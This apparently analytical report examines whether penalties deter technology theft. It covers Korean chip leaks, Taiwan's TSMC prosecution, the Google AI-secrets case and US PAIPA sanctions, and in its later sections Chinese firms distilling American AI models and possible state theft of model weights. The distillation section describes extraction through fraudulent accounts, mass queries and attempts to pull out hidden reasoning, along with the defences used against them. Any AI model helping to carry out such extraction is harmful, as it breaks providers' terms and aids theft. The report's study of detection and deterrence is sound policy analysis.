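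But with so few core-technology cases, a shift of this size would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Thieves may also have moved to valuable technology that was not on the government's list, or investigators may have found more minor cases during the crackdown. The police figures are therefore good evidence of a greater effort to detect theft, but only weak evidence of deterrence.

### Brokers and third companies

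If heavier penalties make engineers afraid to copy files, a foreign chipmaker can still recruit them, directly or through a paid broker, and use what they remember. South Korea's 2025 crackdown covered brokers as well as people who leaked technology. In October, police froze 380 million won in assets belonging to a man suspected of running an unregistered job agency that moved skilled chip workers to a Chinese company (Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to over half of Korea's outbound technology leaks last year* (2026)).

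Recruitment through a new company can look like ordinary hiring, and an engineer who changes jobs may not know whether his new employer wants his general skills or his old employer's process recipes. A former Samsung executive set up the chipmaker Chengdu Gaozhen with a Chinese local government and hired many Korean chip specialists. Investigators concluded that Samsung's DRAM technology had leaked to the company.

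These cases show that thieves had other routes, but not that the new penalties led them to use those routes. CXMT was recruiting Samsung staff in 2016, and the Chengdu Gaozhen case came to light before the 2025 law. To show displacement, we would need to know whether such recruitment grew after the penalties rose, but nobody publishes a yearly count, and much of the recruitment is legal.

China's share of the overseas cases fell from 20 of 27 in 2024 to 18 of 33 in 2025. Cases involving other countries, including Vietnam, Indonesia and the United States, rose from 7 to 15. The police attributed the drop in China's share to cases spreading to more countries, not to fewer attempts to send secrets to China. Chinese buyers using companies in third countries could produce this pattern, and so could an increase in theft for local competitors there.

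### Taiwan's 2022 offence and the TSMC case

In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to cover trade secrets involving "national core key technologies". These include methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. One offence covers taking such secrets for use outside Taiwan, so prosecutors could use it in a case where the alleged beneficiary was a Japanese supplier rather than a foreign government. A company can also be liable for failing to supervise an employee who breaks the law.

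The first chip case under the Act involved Chen Li-ming, a former engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple. Chen had left for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with equipment. In August 2023 he met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, at TSMC's headquarters, where Wu opened a file about the new 2-nanometre process on his work laptop (Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*).

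Over nearly two years, Chen repeatedly asked Wu and another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, for secrets. He wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which remove material to form a chip's circuits, and win orders to supply TSMC's 2-nanometre production lines.

TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and told the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*. Prosecutors charged Chen, Wu and Ko that August. They later charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, another TSMC engineer (Chen Wei-chieh), and a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence (Lu Yi-yin). Investigators had found TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

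The court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026, as 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定* reports:

| Defendant | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron's subsidiary | NT$150 million fine, suspended if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state |

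The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)). Wu and Ko had not appealed. Chen Li-ming's ten-year sentence is more than twice as long as the longest among the American engineers compared in the previous section. Taiwan reached final sentences within 13 months of TSMC's report, while South Korean cases usually take years. Engineers at TSMC now have a very visible example of a colleague going to prison.

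When the thefts began, the heavier penalty was already law, but prosecutors had not yet used it in the chip industry. It did not deter these defendants, though it may have deterred others. A fall in theft after the verdict would be easier to interpret than one after the 2022 amendment, if TSMC kept its monitoring the same. TSMC's checks may deter its staff more than the length of Chen's sentence does.

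The company that stood to gain received a much milder penalty. Its fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) was less than a tenth of UMC's American fine. The court suspended it because the subsidiary had admitted the offence, cooperated with investigators and settled with TSMC. The parent company said that the investigation had found no organisational involvement and no leak of the secrets to outsiders, and that the case had no effect on its business (聯合新聞網's *台積電2奈米洩密案*).

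## The Google AI case and the first trade-secret sanctions, 2024 to 2026

In Taiwan's TSMC case, the engineers went to prison, while the company that stood to benefit paid a modest amount. American prosecutors often cannot reach such companies. In 2026 the United States began imposing sanctions on foreign companies that profit from stolen trade secrets, and on their investors. One of the first cases arose from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, who copied confidential files about AI computing while working at Google.

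### A year of copying

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021. Google hired him in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. According to NDTV Profit, the original indictment dated his uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A check for copied files alone could easily miss this, as it would have missed the 12 handwritten pages in the Samsung case.

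Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages. Only 105 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting cited in Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The secrets concerned Google's custom AI chips, systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google trains and runs large AI models on these machines, but the charges did not involve any model's weights.

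Around June 2022, soon after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. A Zhisuan document from that November said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. Mint reports that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was in the office.

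Google seems not to have come close to catching Ding until December 2023, a year and a half after his first upload. That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024. A check of his records when he resigned, of the kind Toren recommends, could have exposed the copying, but too late to prevent it.

### The espionage verdict and its reversal

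On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each per category of secret. An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

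Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. But at trial they had described the theft as taking place between May 2022 and April 2023, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended during that period that the Chinese government would benefit.

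Prosecutors argued that Ding might have conceived the plan as early as May 2022, but Chhabria had called it a "real stretch" for a jury to be sure of that. Prosecutors also argued that Ding's December 2023 download, after the talent application, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that Ding had completed the theft by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury Ding stole the secrets in December. His order described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

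The ruling may matter less for future cases than it did for Ding. His lawyer said that prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial with a few sentences about what he intended when he downloaded the files. In future cases, prosecutors can base an espionage charge on the later transfer as well as the first copying. An engineer who takes files first and looks for a state partner afterwards will still be harder to convict than one who steals at a state's request.

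The Associated Press reported on 20 October that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. The department can appeal because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. News reports up to that date mention no appeal by Ding.

### Less than a year in prison

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Mint and NDTV Profit, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reported restitution of over $189,000 and a fine of $25,000. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* gives the amounts as $198,000 and $2,500.

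Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, and the probation office had suggested at most six months. These positions differed largely because of the loss figure, which dominates the sentencing guidelines. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that nobody could show he intended to cause it a financial loss. They added that, by Chhabria's account, Ding had made nothing from the files and did not seem able to launch his company. Without a loss, the recommended range was zero to six months.

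Chhabria thought that range was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". But the sentence he imposed was within the 10–16 months the guidelines would have recommended for espionage by a first offender without a provable loss. So even if the Justice Department wins its appeal, Ding's sentence may not rise much unless the court also finds a loss.

Prosecutors said a severe sentence was necessary to warn others in Silicon Valley. The defence replied that the publicity and its consequences were warning enough, because Ding would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, Zhisuan was defunct, and he faced possible removal from the United States. Chhabria said a sentence without custody was "hard to swallow" from the standpoint of either general deterrence (discouraging others) or specific deterrence (discouraging Ding).

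The defence's argument is reasonable for engineers who want to stay in the United States, because a ruined career can be worse for them than a year in prison. It is weaker for someone who plans to run a company in China, because he has already decided to give up his American job. Prison can deter him only if he expects the police to catch him before he leaves. If the chance of punishment is 5%, even the 70 months that prosecutors wanted amounts to an expected sentence of three and a half months, which is little to risk for the chance to found a successful AI company.

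### Who can face sanctions

A prison sentence for Ding did not penalize the companies around him. Congress had passed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) to penalize such companies, and President Biden signed it on 5 January 2023. Its sponsor, Senator Chris Van Hollen, said the aim was "to deter these predatory practices by imposing high costs", and his statement made clear that China was a main target (Mondaq).

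Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must report to Congress at least once a year and name foreign persons in four groups:

- those who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets;
- those who gave significant financial, material or technological support to such a theft;
- entities that anyone in the first two groups owns or controls, or that act for them;
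- chief executives and board members of entities in the first two groups.

The theft must have occurred on or after the day Biden signed the law, and it must pose a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. "Knowingly" includes cases where a person should have known. The clause on supporters does not include that word, so on its face an investor could be listed without having had any reason to suspect a theft. The law also does not require a link to a foreign government, which prosecutors had failed to prove against Ding.

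For each company on the list, the president must impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions. The options include freezing its assets, restricting its access to American exports, blocking its bank transfers and foreign-exchange dealings, and forbidding Americans to make significant investments in it. For individuals, an asset freeze and a visa ban are compulsory. The law gives no power to ban imports of goods. A company that wants to keep products made with its secrets out of the country has to go to the US International Trade Commission, according to the National Law Review.

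Congress made most of the law's provisions mandatory, perhaps to avoid a repeat of December 2018, when the Treasury secretary blocked sanctions over Chinese hacking to protect trade talks. But the president still decides whether a theft was significant and whom to name, and he can waive the sanctions if he tells Congress within 15 days why the waiver serves the national interest. The government imposed no sanctions under the law in its first three years.

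PAIPA could not reach Ding himself, because it covers only foreign persons and treats permanent residents as American.

### The exploit broker

The United States imposed the first sanctions under PAIPA on 24 February 2026, over a theft from an American defence contractor. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight "zero-day exploits" from his employer between 2022 and 2025. These are ways to break into computers through software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. The contractor meant to sell them only to the US government and certain allies. Williams, a former general manager at the firm, sold them for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly counted the Russian government among its customers.

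The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he set up in the United Arab Emirates. For the two companies, it chose an asset freeze, limits on large loans from American banks, and bans on foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers and significant American investment. On the same day, a court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) shows that the new sanctions targeted the brokers and left the original thief to the courts. They probably did the brokers little additional harm, because the Treasury froze the same three parties' assets that day, along with those of four associates, under Obama's 2015 order on hacking. Zelenyuk also seems to have prepared for such measures, since the State Department believed he had created the Emirati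 company partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. A broker that sells to the Russian state and takes payment outside the American banking system can keep operating without access to dollars.

### The incubator

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used PAIPA to sanction five Chinese entities connected with Ding. They were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a training programme for start-ups), two MiraclePlus funds, and a company wholly owned by one of those funds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

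MiraclePlus is a prominent investor founded by Lu Qi, a former senior executive at Microsoft and Baidu. It grew out of the Chinese branch of the American incubator Y Combinator. It has backed the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, both of which are considering share listings in Hong Kong.

Ding had used his experience with Google's systems to apply to the MiraclePlus programme. The State Department said MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake, and it treated that investment as significant support for the theft. *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that this finding does not mean MiraclePlus took anything from Google. The sanctions freeze the five entities' assets under American jurisdiction, restrict their banking and currency transactions, and bar significant American investment in them.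 A Treasury licence gives people who deal with MiraclePlus and its affiliates until 19 January 2027 to wind down that business, but people who deal with Zhisuan get no such period.

MiraclePlus denied that it had invested in Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, it complained that the sanctions had come without warning and said it was in talks to have them lifted. The denial could mean that a different entity put up the money, or that a planned deal didn't go through. The public statements don't settle the matter, and a sanctions listing, unlike a conviction, doesn't require the government to prove its account to a jury.

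The dates are also a problem for the government. Ding made more than half of his year of uploads before PAIPA took effect, and he was still founding Zhisuan in early 2023. The case for sanctions therefore has to rely on the last few months of copying or on the December 2023 download, which Chhabria had refused to treat as part of the crime the jury considered.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, and promised unspecified "necessary measures". In the first days afterwards there was no public sign of a specific countermeasure or of any move to lift the sanctions.

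| | Williams case | Ding case |
|---|---|---|
| What he stole | Eight software exploits | Designs and software for AI supercomputers |
| Prison term | 87 months | 12 months less one day |
| Sanctions under PAIPA | Operation Zero, its owner and an Emirati company | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates |
| Date of sanctions | 24 February 2026 | 19 October 2026 |

### What changes when investors pay

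Sanctions can do little harm to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already called defunct. MiraclePlus has much more to lose. Suppose a fund expects to earn $1 million from a stake in a start-up built on stolen secrets, and sanctions would cost it $50 million in lost investors and blocked payments (both figures are invented). The stake stops being worthwhile once the chance of sanctions exceeds 2%. Even an unlikely penalty can therefore deter an investor with many holdings, because one small investment puts all of them at risk.

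Threatening to punish investors can lower *G*, the thief's own gain in the inequality, even if the founder escapes punishment. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. If funds had turned him away for saying so, the files would have been worth much less to him.

This depends on whether investors can tell a thief from an honest engineer. MiraclePlus could at least have asked Ding how he meant to reproduce his employer's technology. But if funds protect themselves by refusing every founder who recently left an American company, honest founders lose as much as thieves. That weakens the deterrent, just as prosecuting innocent researchers can. Funds are more likely to refuse all such founders if the law lets the government list supporters who had no reason to suspect anything.

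Thieves could also turn to investors with no American assets or dollar accounts to lose. In China these may be local governments, such as the one whose talent programme Ding applied to. Sanctions would then have displaced the financing of stolen technology from private funds to the state, a bad outcome for the United States because the state has less to fear from sanctions than MiraclePlus does.

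How often the government imposes sanctions will probably matter more than which sanctions the law allows. Fang and Li counted about 20 defendants a year in trade-secret cases before mid-2021. If that rate continued, prosecutors charged about 75 people between January 2023 and October 2026. The government imposed sanctions under PAIPA in the cases of two of them. Many of the others had no foreign backer, so the risk to foreign beneficiaries is higher than these numbers suggest. But most thefts never lead to charges, which lowers the risk.

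Delay weakens the threat further. Nearly three years passed between Ding's download and the sanctions, and PAIPA expires in January 2030. Unless Congress extends the law, a similar delay would leave the government no time to use it to sanction the backers of any theft committed after about March 2027.

### How to tell whether it works

The effect on investors should be visible first. Chinese funds that raise dollars are much more exposed to American sanctions than those that raise only yuan at home. If the MiraclePlus case frightened investors, dollar funds should have started to ask founders for proof of where their technology came from, and should have backed fewer recent employees of American technology companies than yuan funds did. Comparing the two groups before and after October 2026 would allow for a general slump in Chinese venture capital, but the comparison would be imperfect because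 some founders would switch from one kind of fund to the other.

To show that the sanctions reduced theft, American companies would have to count how often departing employees copy confidential files, using the same monitoring before and after the sanctions. Evidence that investors had become more careful would not be enough. If sanctions on backers deter theft, copying should fall most among engineers who leave to found or join start-ups that need outside money, and hardly at all among those who go to established firms. A company like Google could make this comparison from its own records, but it would miss anyone who used a method as hard to notice as pasting text into a notes application.

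## The response to copying AI models through their outputs, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Linwei Ding, who copied Google's documents, Chinese AI companies have found a way to copy some of an American model's abilities without taking any files. They ask the model questions and train their own models on the answers. American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing them by name and threatening sanctions. By mid-November the US government had not imposed any for this conduct, so the episode is a rough test of whether attribution deters without punishment.

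### Copying without the weights

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters included the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

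*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a teacher model can also clean up training data and grade the student's attempts at hard problems. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning may be more useful than its answers. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, counts reasoning among the most expensive capabilities to develop, and many American companies hide their models' reasoning from users to prevent copying.

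Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model and can run it at once. Distillation transfers only selected skills, and training the new model still takes computing power. The copier also has to send many requests, often millions, so the victim has a record of them and can cut off the accounts. But distillation bypasses the defences that companies have built around their weights.

The legal status of distillation depends on how the copier obtained the model's outputs and how they are used. Distillation itself is legal and common. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, so a rival that does this without permission breaks its contract.

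Trade-secret theft is harder to establish. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, calls it a "novel question" whether outputs collected through distillation qualify as trade secrets. A company would struggle to show that answers it sells to any paying customer are secret, although it has a better claim to the reasoning it hides. Prosecutors might have a stronger case under the federal law against unauthorised computer access, because the Chinese companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts, but they would still have trouble arresting anyone in China.

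CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for unauthorised copying on behalf of a foreign adversary or a developer under that adversary's jurisdiction. The definition would exclude an American start-up that used similar fake accounts, so it describes a threat to national security more than a kind of theft.

### The accusations

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

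Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In April, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it blamed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" on foreign entities, mainly in China. It promised to share information with American companies and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify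 the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The bill would also allow the president to freeze their assets but not require it, whereas PAIPA requires sanctions on anyone the president names unless he waives them.

The administration nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back for diplomatic reasons before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The Treasury shelved sanctions on Chinese hackers for a similar reason in 2018.

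On 23 July 2026, after Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Chinese state newspaper China Daily responded four days later with *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. They advised American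 companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, all of which are forms of denial rather than punishment.

### What the companies did next

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports on a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives Anthropic's September figure for Moonshot.

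| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million |

The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. It began on the day of the committee vote and continued after NSTM-4 and a formal American message to Beijing. The accusations against Alibaba's competitors do not seem to have persuaded the company to stop.

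Moonshot's total was nearly seven times as high in September as in February, but that comparison is unreliable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the September total may include exchanges it had already counted in February. Anthropic had also been improving its detection, which could account for some of the rise. The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 is better evidence that it continued after February, because Anthropic released that model only in June. The totals don't show whether Moonshot paused before continuing, as the APT1 hackers did after Mandiant exposed them.

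Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to emphasise the problem. There is less evidence from outside the company. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that eight researchers found behaviour in Moonshot's and Z.AI's models that was consistent with training on American models' hidden reasoning, though one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed that "there's no proof".

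Better defences may have achieved more than the accusations. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In late November Reuters reported that Z.AI had missed its target of releasing its next flagship model that month. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

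According to Reuters, Moonshot's work had also slowed, and it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Such displacement is easy because no American company can see the whole market. Copiers can spread their requests across several developers and cloud services. Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' inputs with the companies whose models it hosts. AI developers have also been reluctant to share information with one another for fear of breaking antitrust law.

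The evidence that safeguards work comes mainly from anonymous sources, and a Chinese company that is running late may prefer to blame American obstacles. It is still plausible that the safeguards work. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation measures to affect Chinese companies' interim releases first, because answers from other models are most useful in the later stages of training.

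The threats may also have had some effect. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry ministry what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data. The developers would have had less reason to ask if they expected no consequences.

### Replies from China

Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in China's progress, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

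American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing encourages Chinese manufacturers to use distillation to make AI cheaper, although the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models.

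The American companies weakened their complaint by training their own models on data scraped from the internet, in ways that may have broken the law. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mocks this reversal with the phrase "How the turn tables". Scraping does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts, but it may make other governments less willing to treat distillation as theft.

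### Sanctions in stages

Just Security argues for sanctions on the grounds that Chinese companies gain a great deal from distillation and expect to lose almost nothing, which is close to the reasoning in the inequality. It proposes three stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and to freeze the assets of the engineers, executives and account resellers involved. If the companies continued, he would freeze their own assets and bar Americans from dealing with them.

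Officials would attach conditions for lifting the penalties at each stage. A company that faced every penalty at once, with no way to get them lifted, would have little reason to change its behaviour. The resellers might be the easiest to deter, because they depend on access to American services and many may have no stake in Chinese AI.

Just Security also argues that discretion gives the president leverage, since he can withhold a penalty in return for better conduct. But he can also withhold it for unrelated reasons, as the Trump administration apparently did with DeepSeek. If Chinese companies expect trade talks to take priority, the threat of a penalty deters them much less.

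The government may also struggle to prove how much distillation matters. The September advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and its V3 model, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5 was released in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. An error like this might not prevent an Entity List designation, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American interests, but it makes the accusation easier for the companies to dispute.

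CNAS bases its argument on the volume of copying, citing an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples totaling an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges. If all the exchanges were of similar length, its share was 1.4–3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so DeepSeek may have collected far more elsewhere.

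Measuring the benefit of distillation directly would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS concedes that outsiders can't do this, and that China's strength on technical benchmarks could reflect either distillation or its developers' priorities. It argues that companies in a competitive market would not keep distilling if it didn't help them. Their continued distilling is good evidence that it helps, but not that it is central to their work.

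Sanctions could also harm people who have copied nothing. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and American companies have built products on Chinese models whose weights are public. A loosely worded ban could cover ordinary research, such as the use of distillation by the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, to develop its open model Olmo 3. Under a House bill introduced in October, a federal standards agency and the industry would first define a distillation attack and then write voluntary standards against it, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

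Z.AI's case suggests that the first stage might achieve little. The Commerce Department put the company, then usually called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By mid-2026, according to the September advisory, it had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The case is an imperfect test, because the listing had nothing to do with distillation and stopping distillation would not have got Z.AI off the list. But Bessent's threat of a listing can hardly deter a company that is already listed. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

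### Penalties for other conduct

In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list that month, but over the suspected diversion of chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but these covered chips and chipmaking equipment and did not include the distillation bill.

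A rule that took effect on 19 November could harm the accused companies much more. It requires certain data centres abroad to get an American licence before they supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. If Moonshot lost all such access, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. But the rule applies whether or not a company distils American models, so stopping would not spare Moonshot the delay. Scarcer computing power could also make distillation more attractive, because a good answer from an American model saves a developer some of the work of producing its own. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. If so, the rule could reduce copying by making it harder.

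## How far the record applies to state theft of model weights

A government could steal a model's weights without the owner noticing, whereas distillation leaves the owner a record of requests. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, and in none of them is a government known to have taken a frontier model's weights. Predictions about how governments would respond to threats therefore rest on thefts of older kinds of secrets, which differ from weights in several ways.

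### Known thefts and attempts

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts one permanent leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and arguably a second. It cites press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both sets of weights were posted online for anyone to download, and a spy would want to avoid that publicity.

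Much of the recent information comes from Google, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at other companies. In February 2026 Google reported frequent attempts at distillation but no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, the category that includes state hackers. In May it still considered frontier models hard to compromise directly, but said the plug-ins and other tools around them were increasingly vulnerable, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*.

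By September Google was reporting that spies and extortion gangs were increasingly going after proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The findings, published in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, cover the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a gang stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both. According to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), a company that generates media with AI lost source code, prompts and model scripts.

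The clearest state-linked case involves a group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China. Between September 2023 and November 2025, it stole data from American and Canadian research institutions. It looked for information on AI, military strategy, unmanned vehicles and medicine, according to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of the intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. Infosecurity Magazine reports that another China-aligned group, TA419, has tried since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Both campaigns are good evidence that Chinese spies want to know about American AI, but the published accounts do not mention stolen frontier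 weights.

Extortion gangs have to tell their victims what they stole, while spies benefit from going undetected. Criminals would therefore account for most known cases even if governments had stolen more models.

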